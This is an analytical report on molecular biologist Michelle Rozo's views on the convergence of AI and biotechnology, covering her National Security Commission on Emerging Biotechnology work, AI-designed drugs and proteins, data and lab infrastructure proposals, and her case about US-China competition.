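# Michelle Rozo's views on the convergence of AI and biotechnology

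## Who Michelle Rozo is and what she means by the convergence of AI and biotechnology

Michelle Rozo is a molecular biologist and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that Congress created to advise it on biotechnology and defense. She has worked on the subject as a laboratory scientist, a Pentagon official, a White House adviser and an executive at an investment firm that serves US national security. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up biotechnology at every stage, from designing a molecule to manufacturing it, and that the US government is poorly organized to support such a technology.

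Biotechnology uses living cells, or parts of them, to make useful things. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) defines emerging biotechnology as the disciplines and techniques that let people engineer biology for medicine, agriculture and manufacturing, and gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. The commission calls the convergence of this field with AI "AIxBio".

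### Career and present posts

According to her official biography, NSCEB's *Dr. Michelle Rozo*, Rozo earned a doctorate in biology at Johns Hopkins University and studied severe infectious diseases as a staff scientist with the Naval Medical Research Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland. At the Department of Defense, she was principal director for biotechnology in the office responsible for research and engineering. In 2021 and 2022, she was director of technology and national security at the National Security Council, where she advised the president and the national security adviser on biotechnology policy. The biography also lists her as vice president of technical capabilities at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in new technology for national security. In that job she sees what private companies are building. Part of her work there is also to get such technology adopted, which is relevant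 when she argues for it.

She was still vice chair on August 4, 2026, when she testified before a Senate Finance subcommittee. In *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*, Rozo (2026) told the senators that she now works with the intelligence community on emerging technologies, but she did not name her employer. It may still be In-Q-Tel, which fits that description and is listed as her workplace in the undated biography.

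### The commission and its documents

Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The law, reproduced in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), provides for 12 members. The chairs and ranking minority members of the two Armed Services committees appoint eight of them, half from Congress and half from outside, and the party leaders in each chamber appoint the other four. The two ranking minority members jointly choose the vice chair. NSCEB's home page now lists 11 commissioners: four sitting legislators, including the chair, Senator Todd Young, and seven outside experts, including Rozo and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

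The law requires the commission to review "emerging biotechnology and associated technologies" and recommend what the United States should do about them for its defense. The law does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The commission took up AI as one of the associated technologies, and the commissioners and their staff chose how much weight to give it.

Rozo's post as vice chair ends with the commission, whose authority expires on December 31, 2026, according to its September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). Congress first set the end date at 18 months after the final report, which would have been October 2026. The *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (Bill Sponsor), a 2024 House bill, proposed the December date instead. There is no sign of a further extension, and the October newsletter, excerpted in NSCEB (2026), opened with a count of 85 days left.

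Its publications relevant to AI are these:

- January 2024: four white papers on AIxBio. NSCEB's *White Paper 1* (2024) is an introduction and NSCEB's *White Paper 2* (2024) a set of examples. The third covers biological risks, and the last, NSCEB's *White Paper 4* (2024), covers policy options.
- Early 2024: the interim report, on how the commission proposed to carry out its mission. The website files it under 2023, but NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) places its release at the beginning of 2024.
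- April to July 2024: papers on the security of gene synthesis, on data and standards for AIxBio, and on biological data, all with their dates in NSCEB's *Latest Work* (2026).
- April 2025: the final report, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), with 49 recommendations.
- Winter of 2025–26: discussion papers on the future of science, competition with China, and regulation. NSCEB (2026) credits all three to its staff.

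The copy of the final report now on the commission's website is a file from July 2026. Its cover is still dated April 2025, and neither the table of contents nor the executive summary lists any revisions, so its positions are best dated to April 2025. Rozo told the Senate that Congress had acted on 40 of the 49 recommendations and that 26 provisions had become law. In its August newsletter, NSCEB (2026) counts a recommendation as acted on once it has seen bipartisan legislative action in either chamber, even if it has not been enacted.

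The white papers are the least direct evidence of Rozo's own views. Staff wrote them with input from the commissioners, and the first two end with a notice that their contents "do not necessarily represent positions officially adopted by the Commission". The final report contains adopted positions, but they belong to the commissioners as a group. The report's most direct statement of her views is the opening message she signed with Young, which says that biotechnology, "coupled with artificial intelligence", will transform defense, industry, food and health care.

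The sources for Rozo's own words are her testimony and interviews, not all of which concern AI. Her prepared statement of August 2026 is about China and the supply of medicines and does not mention AI. She went into much more detail in a 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*, alongside Jason Kelly. Kelly chaired the commission at the time and runs Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that sells cell engineering. He gave most of the technical explanations, so it is easy to credit Rozo with things he said.

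### Two kinds of AI tool

In White Paper 1, the commission's staff distinguished two kinds of AI that people tend to confuse: chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, and biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data instead of prose.

| | LLM chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Vast amounts of written material, mostly from the internet | Biological data such as genetic sequences, microscope images or 3-D structures |
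| Output | Answers in plain language | Predictions, simulations or a better understanding of biological data |
| Skill required | None: anyone can type a question | Knowledge of both biology and computer science |
| Use in biology (2024) | Uneven, but helpful for tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment | A wide range of predictive tasks |

Proteins show why the second kind matters. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Reading the order of the amino acids is now cheap, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. The staff put the number of unique proteins with an experimentally determined structure at around 100,000, against billions of known sequences, which is at most about one structure for every 10,000 sequences. A design tool learns from proteins whose sequence and shape are both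 known, then predicts the shape of the rest. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example, and according to the commission's final report, such tools have predicted hundreds of millions of structures. A researcher who means to build a drug on one of these predictions still has to check it in the laboratory.

The staff's two categories overlap more than the table suggests. White Paper 2 includes ProGen, a Salesforce model that generates proteins not found in nature, with functions the researcher specifies. It works much like a chatbot, except that it learned from protein sequences. The two kinds of model therefore differ in their training data and output, but not necessarily in their underlying method. General models have also become more prominent since 2024. The commission's staff had given chatbots a minor supporting role, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's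 *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025) names advanced general-purpose models alongside specialized biological ones in its definition of AIxBio, as a source of new capabilities.

### One drug, from design to factory

Rozo uses "convergence" to mean something broader than either kind of tool. She told ChinaTalk that biotechnology is "inherently a convergent technology" because its progress depends on AI, laboratory automation and semiconductors, and perhaps one day on quantum computing. The commission wrote in its final report that AI, engineering and automation are moving biology from a field of discovery to "a field of design", a change chemistry went through in the 1880s and physics in the 1940s. This means that biologists, who have mostly studied what evolution produced, can now begin to specify what they want and build it.

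Suppose a company wants a new protein drug against a cancer. It would start with software that proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a shape able to bind to a chosen target in the body. Rozo said that AI tools had started to design drugs with new targets and new types of molecular interaction. As of 2024, she said, this worked "somewhat well" for small molecules, the class that includes most pills, and was at an early stage for proteins. Kelly explained that a model might be able to design such a drug without fully simulating the human body. Given enough laboratory data on how human cells respond to different proteins, it could learn the pattern and propose a protein that treats the disease without setting off a dangerous immune reaction.

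At this point the drug is a string of letters in a file. The next step is gene synthesis, in which a customer sends a DNA sequence to a specialist company, which makes the molecule and mails it back in a tube. Cells that receive this DNA can then produce the protein. Customers pay by the letter, which Kelly compared to charging a programmer a few cents for every bit of code. Each amino acid takes three letters of DNA, so a protein of 300 amino acids needs 900. At an illustrative five cents a letter, one version costs $45 and a thousand variants cost $45,000. Rozo did not describe a role for AI in the synthesis itself. She said the industry writes short pieces of DNA well, but long ones remain technically difficult.

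The protein then has to be tested. Automated laboratories can make and test many variants in parallel, and in a cloud lab, researchers order experiments remotely and robots carry them out. White Paper 2 cites Emerald Cloud Lab, where AI-powered robots create and check proteins and DNA. Each result links a sequence to what it does in practice, which provides the training data needed for the next design model. Kelly described this loop, while Rozo spoke about how difficult the lab work is. She said that living material is hard to work with reproducibly, and that the field has to understand biology better before it can engineer it efficiently and at scale.

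Rozo added most to Kelly's account on clinical trials. She pointed out that quite different AI models can use health records and data from earlier trials to help plan a better trial, for instance by selecting the patients most likely to show the drug's effect. These models do not rely on the "language" of DNA. She also said that AI could shorten the Food and Drug Administration's approval process, but did not explain how.

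The last step is manufacturing, where Rozo mentioned the robotics on the production line. The staff's White Paper 2 gives a more concrete example, in which researchers at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim combined AI with their spectroscopy equipment, which identifies substances by the light they absorb or scatter, and could check the quality of a biological medicine while the line was running. Rozo also wants manufacturing to shape the first step. She said that many laboratory successes fail to reach industrial scale, and that engineers who design "with manufacturability in mind" would get from lab to market sooner.

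In summary, she said the whole pathway could go faster through "different types of different models". No single system does all of it. She was describing AI's potential. In the same interview, she said that AI had not yet had the hoped-for effect on the drug market, and both she and Kelly thought biology had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment", the point at which AI visibly transforms the field.

### Wider than drug discovery

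Rozo's claim is broader than "AI for drug discovery," though people often treat the two as the same. Discovery is only the first step in the story above, in which researchers find a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it. The staff's White Paper 2 describes it as the digital screening of millions of compounds, along with the search for new targets, and notes that the first AI-designed drugs had entered clinical trials in the previous two years. Rozo's claim also covers trials, approval and manufacturing, so it is harder to satisfy. A company that finds its molecules in half the time satisfies the narrower claim about discovery, even if just as many of its drugs fail in patients.

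Her claim also covers uses outside medicine. She told ChinaTalk about engineered cells that could make the active ingredients of drugs without the toxic runoff of chemical plants, replace chemicals that now come from petroleum, or produce fuel and lubricants close to where troops need them. The staff's 11 examples in White Paper 2 include drug discovery, an AI search for proteins that keep bread fresh longer, tractors and drones that monitor crops, and an Idaho National Laboratory project that lets a biofuel refinery adjust itself to different plant material. Many of the examples still concern health, which the staff attribute to the country's long record of investment in it.

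The list is thin evidence. Several entries rely on the websites of companies that sell the product, and hardly any report a measured gain, so the paper shows that people were using AI across biotechnology in early 2024 but shows little about how much it helped. Some entries also stretch the term AIxBio. The staff count a drone that photographs a dry field and software that finds an aneurysm on a scan, but these use AI to analyze images of living things rather than to design biology, so they have little to do with the move from discovery to design.

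Rozo treats convergence as a problem of government as much as a description of technology. She said that federal agencies each have a mission and keep to their "swim lanes", and that most do good work inside them. But the Energy Department funds biotechnology for energy and the health department funds it for health, although the same advance in engineering cells could serve energy, health and the military. She attributed part of the problem to training, because scientists of her generation learned one discipline. People fluent in AI, biology and semiconductors are so rare that she called them "unicorns", and private companies can pay them far more than the government does.

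## How far AI has sped up biology, and what holds it back

In March 2024, a ChinaTalk host asked Rozo how anyone would recognize a "ChatGPT moment" for DNA. She gave two signs: far more AI-designed drugs passing clinical trials, and working designs unlike anything in nature. In April 2025 she told Congress that the moment was arriving, which was premature by her own criteria.

### More drugs through clinical trials

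Rozo said that nearly 95% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and that perhaps 6% to 8% of AI-designed drugs were passing. She would look for that figure to reach 70% or 80%.

This is a very large jump, because a drug has to get through every stage in turn. As an illustration, suppose there are four equally hard stages: three phases of trials, then the regulator's review. If 5% of drugs succeed overall, about 47% pass each stage, since 0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05. For 70% to succeed overall, about 91% must pass each stage. Improving one stage is not nearly enough. If AI doubled the pass rate at the first stage to about 95% and changed nothing else, overall success would only rise from 5% to 10%. (Real stages are not equally hard. The middle phase of trials, where a company first gets good evidence on whether the drug works, is usually the worst.)

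Jordan Schneider, one of the hosts, thought even reaching 50% was a "crazy" idea, because it would seem to require a predictive model of a whole human or animal.

The success rate also lags, because a drug counts as a success only after it has finished its last trial and the regulator has approved it. The rate in any given year therefore mostly reflects the design tools of several years earlier. Rozo acknowledged that both of her signs are delayed.

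Early results are mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted the AI-discovered molecules that had completed each phase by the end of 2023. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. At those rates, at most 35% of the molecules entering trials would pass every stage. That is half of Rozo's lower figure, though ten molecules are too few to give a reliable Phase II rate.

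NSCEB's final report, in April 2025, cited Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly lung disease, as a glimpse of what AI could do. The drug, one of the best-known designed with AI, has since had a good result in a small trial. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. But each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. The result is encouraging for this drug but provides little evidence about AI-designed drugs in general.

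### Designs unlike anything in nature

The evidence is stronger for AI's ability to design proteins and genomes. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes esmGFP, an AI-designed protein that glowed green when researchers made it. It shares only 58% of its amino acids with the closest known fluorescent protein. The paper also describes how King and colleagues used AI to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 (about one in 20) were viable, and some of these were fitter than the natural viruses used as templates.

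Whether this meets Rozo's test depends on what has to be new, as she asked for things never seen before "with new functions". The sequences are new, but the functions are mostly old. Many natural proteins glow green, and the new viruses infect bacteria much as their template does. She also thought the moment would be clear only once such designs reached mainstream markets, and neither is a commercial product.

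AI-run laboratories also bear on the claim that AI speeds up biology, though they were not one of her signs. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, Kelly's company, reported on an experiment in which GPT-5 designed reactions, robots ran them, and the model used the results in the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, they had cut the cost of producing one test protein by 40%. The gain is real, but it is limited to a single protein, and both companies sell the technology involved. *Scientific American* has asked whether such laboratories can be trusted to get the science right, in an article that NSCEB featured in its July 2026 newsletter.

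### "Arriving" in April 2025

Rozo told a House Armed Services subcommittee on April 8, 2025, that "we are arriving at" the ChatGPT moment for biotechnology (*Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*). She expected decades of breakthroughs to happen "seemingly overnight".

The signs she was watching for did not yet support this. Few drugs that entered trials around the time of the ChinaTalk interview could have completed every stage by then, so the success rate could not have shown the change she was looking for. The bacteriophage genomes came later in 2025. NSCEB was also more cautious than Rozo, its vice chair. In its final report, published the same week, it wrote that biotechnology "has not yet reached its inflection point" and that a ChatGPT moment was still to come.

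Rozo also changed her definition of biology's ChatGPT moment. In her testimony, it consists of a technological leap and its "wide-spread public embrace". In 2024, she had warned that the public might have nothing to embrace, because private companies own most of the tools and data. ChatGPT was open to anyone, whereas biology might reach its moment inside one company or country without the rest of society noticing.

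The warning is reasonable, but it makes her claim harder to test, since a lack of visible progress could mean the progress is secret. This is less of a problem for drugs, because a company that keeps its model private still has to show a regulator its trial results before it can sell the drug.

The most generous reading is that Rozo was making a forecast. Her audience also matters, because the commission was asking Congress to spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years, and lawmakers have more reason to hurry if the moment is already arriving than if it may be years off.

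### The "researcher-years" figure

In the same testimony, Rozo said that AI models were predicting protein structures and designing drugs, and that this would once have taken "hundreds of millions of researcher-years". She gave no source, but the number probably comes from AlphaFold, whose public database holds a little over 200 million predicted structures. The commission wrote in its final report that such work once took "months or even years". At six months to one year of a researcher's time per structure, 200 million structures would take 100 million to 200 million researcher-years.

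The arithmetic works for protein structures and gives a fair idea of how much AlphaFold has produced, but it is a poor guide to how much faster biology now moves. It doesn't measure time saved, because nobody was going to work through 200 million structures by hand, and researchers still have to check the predictions they rely on. It also doesn't cover drug design, which Rozo included in the same claim.

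### The shortage of data

Rozo named four things that hold the field back: too little biological data, the difficulty of writing long DNA, poor reproducibility, and the step from the laboratory to large-scale manufacturing. *Policy Options for AIxBio*, the fourth white paper by NSCEB's staff, proposed remedies for some of these problems, which the commission was still considering. The table lists the main ones.

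| Staff option, January 2024 | Final report, April 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A central office to collect and standardize biological data | A "Web of Biological Data" under the Energy Department, plus federal standards for AI-ready data | Bills introduced for both; a narrower provision on defense data is law |
| A supercomputer for biotechnology, and a biology version of the National AI Research Resource | Computing power as part of six Centers for Biotechnology at national laboratories | Large federal programs exist for AI in science generally |
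| A national network of cloud labs | A network under the National Science Foundation (NSF), with at least five new labs | Bill introduced; NSF has funded 20 teams under its own program |
| An AIxBio consortium and a defense "sandbox" for trying out uses | Neither is among the headline recommendations | No bill listed in the commission's 2026 newsletters |

Data got the most attention. AlphaFold's developers could train it because scientists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank with structures, each with strict quality checks and a full description of how it was obtained. Most biological data is much less ready to use, and researchers often have to find, clean and combine datasets by hand before they can train a model.

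Under the commission's plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would define what makes data "AI-ready". At a minimum, the data would have to be available in raw form and include the experimental controls and a machine-readable description. The Web of Biological Data would give researchers one place to find it, with tighter access rules for sensitive material such as human health records. A separate project would sequence the DNA of plants, animals, fungi and microbes found on public land.

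Rozo has personally backed the standards bill, saying in ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership* that scientists need "high-quality biological data curated for discovery". But standards and sequencing are not enough. Kelly told ChinaTalk that the main shortage is of labels, because a model needs data labelled with what each gene does, just as an image model needs pictures labelled as showing dogs. Sequencing DNA from a national park produces many new genes but few labels. Researchers have to find out what the genes do by experiment, so the data plan depends heavily on laboratories.

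Congress has moved slowly on these proposals. According to Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025), the commission's chair was preparing four AI-biotechnology bills in August 2025 and had already offered the data web as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A stand-alone data web bill did not appear until June 2026. NSCEB's *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource* lists it as introduced, along with the bills on public lands and cloud labs.

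GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists a section on biological data for AI in the defense act that the president signed in December 2025. *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025) reports that biological data generated with Defense Department money must be collected and stored so that AI can analyze it. This requirement covers only one department's data, while the commission wanted to connect data from across the government.

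The commission's tallies show the same gap between bills and laws. Between June 1 and August 1, 2026, the number of recommendations with some legislative action rose from 36 to 40, according to NSCEB. The number of provisions signed into law stayed at 26, including some that only partly reflect a recommendation.

### Computing and cloud labs

The commission's staff had suggested a high-performance computing cluster just for biotechnology. In the final report, the commission instead made computing one of several services that its proposed Centers for Biotechnology would offer, alongside expensive instruments and room for large projects that might fail.

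The government has since put a lot of money into AI for science, though not specifically for biology. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led program with 278 projects. Some of this money may not be new, as Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, covered reports that the office of Darío Gil, who leads the program, was diverting research funds to it. Gil disputed those reports. NSF has also started turning the general-purpose National AI Research Resource from a pilot into a permanent program.

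Cloud labs have done best. Of the commission's proposals, they most directly address Rozo's complaint about reproducibility, because a robot can repeat a procedure exactly and record every step. They would also produce the labeled data that Kelly wanted. The commission asked for at least two new labs at first and at least three more later. NSF initially offered up to $100 million for a network, then announced $380 million for 20 teams in July 2026.

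This is far more than the commission's minimum, and it happened without the cloud lab bill. But not all the labs are for biology. A materials scientist leads the $20 million lab at Penn State, and any time spent there on new alloys or battery materials does not ease the shortage of biological data. Automation does not guarantee reproducible results either. Robots remove differences between technicians, but living cells still vary from batch to batch, and a robot can consistently repeat a badly designed experiment.

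### Writing DNA and scaling up

The difficulty of writing long DNA has the weakest remedy, since none of the staff's innovation options deals with it directly. The Centers for Biotechnology might take it on, because they are meant for hard research problems, but Congress would have to create them first. Kelly thought more investment would help a great deal. The cost of writing DNA has fallen much more slowly than the cost of reading it, and researchers who pay for every letter can afford fewer experiments. This limit will matter more as AI models propose longer designs, up to whole genomes.

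Much of what holds back manufacturing is economic. Rozo told ChinaTalk that the market will keep paying for new drugs, but that chemicals made by living cells have to compete with an established petroleum industry and will not replace its products without government support. AI can help engineers design a microbe that grows well in a large tank, but a small company still needs a tank and customers willing to pay more.

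The white paper had no option for this either, but the final report proposed a network of facilities where companies can try out production before committing to a full-size plant. NSCEB describes two 2026 House bills, one for at least two facilities under the Energy Department and another for at least three under the Commerce Department. The second covers only products other than drugs. The December 2025 defense act went further in one respect by allowing Pentagon research support to go toward designing and building biomanufacturing plants.

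### The BioCATALYST network

The most ambitious plan, BioCATALYST, would join data, computing and automated laboratories in one system. It comes from a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The commission sponsored the committee's work, and the committee wrote in its *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) that the commission "should recommend" BioCATALYST. People sometimes credit the plan to the commission itself. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the commission recommended it "alongside" the National Academies.

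The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead the effort. The Energy Department would help build the computing and data hubs, the health department and NSF would plan the laboratories, and NIST would set the standards that let them work together. Researchers could share most results openly, while a classified level would serve military and intelligence needs.

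The committee expected the network to take eight to ten years to mature, if money and political support were available. That is much longer than the three years the commission warned the United States has to act, and Rozo describes breakthroughs that happen overnight. The committee gave no total cost, because it would depend on how much existing equipment and data the network could use.

The commission took up many parts of BioCATALYST, including shared data, cloud labs and computing at national laboratories, but spread them across civilian agencies. BioCATALYST itself is not among the final report's headline recommendations. It also does not appear in the title of any publication, bill or press release that NSCEB had listed by early November 2026, less than two months before the commission's authority was due to expire.

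## Why Rozo links US leadership in AI to US leadership in biotechnology

Rozo wants more data, laboratories and factories partly because she thinks China could otherwise take the lead in biotechnology. She made most of this case on February 1, 2024, at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which published the transcript as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). That commission is separate from the one she serves on, though both advise Congress.

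Her case is spread across testimony and interviews. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

| Step | How directly Rozo says it |
|---|---|
| AI will drive progress across biotechnology | Outright |
| Whoever holds the largest and most diverse biological data has a chance to win | Outright |
| China is better organized for research that combines AI and biology | Outright, but hedged: it "appears" so |
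| US agencies work in silos and handle converging technologies badly | Outright |
| Losing the lead would cost supply chains, military capability and influence over norms | She names each risk; the link to AI is inferred |
| US leadership in AI and in biotechnology therefore depend on each other | Inferred |

Rozo's evidence mainly supports one direction of the link, that a country behind in AI would struggle to lead in biotechnology. She talks at length about how AI helps biotechnology and says very little about how biotechnology helps AI. She told ChinaTalk that biotechnology might one day change how companies make semiconductors, which AI runs on, but she left the explanation to Kelly, who said only that biology is good at placing atoms.

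### AI as the driver of progress

In her written statement for the hearing, Rozo (2024) said AI would increasingly affect every area of biotechnology research, from discovery to manufacturing. She told the panel that biology's "ChatGPT moment" would probably come from combining the two fields.

However, much of what slows biotechnology lies outside AI, such as the cost of factories and the length of clinical trials. A lead in AI evidently does not produce a lead in biotechnology by itself. American companies make the leading general AI models, yet according to a news summary in NSCEB's August 2026 newsletter, the commission had recently found the United States falling behind China in key areas of biotechnology.

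Rozo can reply that she has never asked for AI alone, since she also wants better infrastructure, more trained workers and simpler regulation. That is fair, but it makes AI one of several inputs, which weakens the link between leadership in AI and leadership in biotechnology.

### Biological data as "the new oil"

Rozo told the 2024 hearing that "data truly is the new oil" for biotechnology. A month later, she told ChinaTalk that whoever has the largest or most diverse "code base" of genetic information "has a chance to win out". Diversity matters because any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA, so a model may learn less about what proteins can do from a million more human genomes than from the genomes of a much smaller set of unfamiliar microbes.

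Her main examples were two Chinese institutions. The National Genomics Data Center, founded in 2019, acts as a clearinghouse for the country's genetic data. The China National GeneBank holds tens of millions of samples from people, plants, animals and microbes. BGI, a Chinese sequencing company, built and runs the GeneBank for the government. According to Rozo, it became a giant after a $1.5 billion state bank loan in 2010, which let it buy 128 sequencing machines from the American company Illumina. BGI also sells cheap sequencing to foreign researchers, which can give it access to their data. The company denies that the state owns or controls it.

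Kelly points out that models need labeled data, not just raw sequences. Tens of millions of samples in a freezer are therefore a poor measure of how well a country can train models, though a country with enough automated laboratories could turn them into labeled data.

No one outside China seems to know how good its collection of genetic data is, either. When the panel asked how much American data it contained, Rozo said she had no access to a comprehensive assessment and that even her figures for the number of sequences were probably outdated.

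She was more worried about an imbalance in access. Foreign researchers cannot use the GeneBank, while anyone can use many American databases. Speaking in her "personal capacity", she said she would not want to copy the Chinese model. She suggested building larger American databases that are "accessible but secure", so that China's would matter less. But data, unlike oil, can be copied, so a larger database open to everyone would also help Chinese laboratories. It would give the United States an advantage only if access were restricted or American researchers made better use of the same data.

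### Chinese organization

Rozo wrote that the Chinese system appears "better oriented towards convergent AIxBio research" because the government has treated the combination as a national priority for years. She pointed to China's 2022 bioeconomy plan, which calls for integrating biotechnology with information technology, and to an estimate that Chinese governments had put over $100 billion into the life sciences. In spoken remarks, she added that China deliberately places AI researchers and biologists in the same clusters.

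Her two leading company examples are weaker than they sound:

- **Insilico Medicine** said its AI had cut a drug discovery process that normally takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars to 18 months, at a fraction of the cost. This was the company's own claim, which Rozo took from a 2021 article about its fundraising. It covers discovery only. Four years later, its best-known drug had completed one small trial in patients with lung fibrosis.
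- **BioMap**, co-founded by the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, advertised the first life science foundation model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The figure comes from BioMap's website. It describes the size of the model, and says nothing about whether its predictions are better than those of a smaller one.

Such companies are also hard to assign to one country. Insilico has headquarters in Hong Kong and New York, and BioMap has an office in Palo Alto, California, according to NSCEB's final report. XtalPi, another of Rozo's examples, has a branch in Boston, and its three founders were all postdoctoral researchers at MIT. She treats such ties as a way for China to acquire American knowledge. They also show that American investors, patients and universities have a share in what these companies achieve.

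According to Rozo's statement, China spent $77 billion on basic and applied research in all fields in 2018, compared with $200 billion in the United States. But China puts about 80% of its research money into experimental development, the work of turning existing knowledge into products, compared with 62% in the United States. Rozo concluded that China builds on American science and funds the development that the US government leaves to the market. This is plausible, though the figures do not separate out biology, let alone AI for biology.

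Another witness on the same panel, Ngor Luong of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified about some of the Chinese system's limits: fundraising by government investment funds had fallen 35% in 2022, China had only a tenth of the AI workers it needed, and US controls on advanced chips would probably slow its progress in the short term. Top-down planning cannot quickly fix a shortage of people or chips. Rozo told ChinaTalk that the Chinese system has limitations but did not describe them.

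### From "close race" to "DeepSeek moment"

In February 2024, Rozo called the United States a global leader in biotechnology. She said it was difficult to compare the United States and China in AI or biotechnology, but that some signs suggested "a close race". She also wrote that the United States "lacks understanding" of China's biotechnology as a whole and knows most about the Chinese drug industry.

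By April 2025, Rozo sounded much more certain. She told the House subcommittee that China was already overtaking the United States in some key areas and was having a "DeepSeek moment". DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose low-cost model had surprised American competitors that January. She meant that Chinese companies were developing drugs more cheaply and quickly, some of them first-in-class, meaning they treat a disease in a way no earlier drug does. Multinational companies were paying to license them. She expected agriculture to follow, then industry and perhaps defense.

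The licensing deals are good evidence, because a company that pays for a drug has usually examined it closely. Western drug companies have continued to invest in Chinese biotechs since then, and *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reported that they have invested tens of billions of dollars. But Rozo did not say that AI had designed the licensed drugs. Lower labor costs or faster trials could also explain the deals, so the "DeepSeek moment" supports her view of Chinese biotechnology more than her view of AI.

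Other evidence in the 2025 testimony is weaker. Rozo repeated that China had overtaken the United States in international patent applications in 2019, but left out her 2024 caveat that patent counts do not necessarily indicate real advances.

Her change of tone between 2024 and 2025 probably reflects real Chinese gains, at least in drugs. It is less clear who is ahead overall. In April 2025, NSCEB still credited the United States with more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country, though these mostly measure past success. It also reported that Chinese spending on drug research had grown 400-fold in a decade, but that growth started from a low base. Neither comparison shows who leads in AI for biology.

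### Government silos

Rozo complains that US agencies stay in their "swim lanes", and she contrasts them with China's system. She told ChinaTalk that the United States does not look at technologies "in a cross-cutting way, and their system does". She also thinks Beijing tolerates more risk and can fund a field from the top down.

At the 2024 hearing, she gave an example of the problem. The government classifies businesses by industry, but a biotechnology company may belong to agriculture, chemicals or medicine. As a result, officials cannot properly measure the country's biotechnology economy. They also have little idea where its raw materials and laboratory supplies come from. Rozo said she was jealous of another witness, who could describe the battery supply chain in detail.

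One objection is that scattered funding has served American science well. Several agencies with different goals can back rival ideas, while a single plan may back the wrong one everywhere. The commission partly accepts this, writing in its final report that trying to "out-China China" would be a losing strategy. Rozo also told ChinaTalk that most new technology now comes from outside the government, which limits what better coordination in Washington can achieve. Her case for coordination is stronger in regulation, official statistics and military purchasing, where companies have to deal with the government as it is.

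### What the United States would lose

When asked what "wild success" for China would look like, Rozo discussed misuse first, then supply chains. She described BDO, a chemical used in plastics, with worldwide sales of about $5 billion. Most BDO comes from petroleum, and most of the supply comes from factories in China, mainly in Xinjiang. An American company has engineered cells that make BDO from corn and was building a plant in Iowa. Rozo warned that China could still win this market because the existing product is cheap and Beijing is more willing to subsidize factories.

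NSCEB cited a 2024 industry survey in which 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese companies for at least some of their manufacturing. The best known of these Chinese companies is WuXi AppTec, a contract manufacturer.

Rozo's military argument is that engineered cells could make fuel, lubricants and medicines near the front, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its army access to civilian advances. She also wrote that the United States and China are competing over the rules for developing and using biotechnology, but she gave no example of a rule that was settled in China's favor because of its scientific strength. Her best example of Chinese influence is that American seed companies wait for Beijing's approval before they sell a new engineered crop at home, because China could otherwise reject American grain. China has this power because it buys so much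 food, and an American lead in AI would not remove it.

In 2025 Rozo said that "just because you invent the future… doesn't mean you get to control it," urging the US to turn its inventions into products. The same point reveals a larger gap in her argument. If inventing something does not secure the market for it, then leading in AI-designed biology does not secure supply chains either. The BDO plant, for example, needs customers and cheap capital more than a better model.

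### Whether "race" is the right word

Rozo and the commission both describe the competition as a race. The word suggests one winner, although a cancer drug from Shanghai can also save patients in Ohio. Calling it a race may also misdiagnose the problem. Rozo listed stagnant research funding, poor infrastructure, weak commercialization and investors who ignore everything except medicine, all of which would hold the country back even without competition from China. The commission similarly wrote that the United States was "tripping over our own shoelaces".

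The best reply is that a supplier can cut off its customers, as China did in late 2024 when it ended US access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. The commission fears China could do the same with medicines. That risk is a good reason to have a second source for essential drugs, but a weaker reason to slow down Chinese research, which the commission also wants to do.

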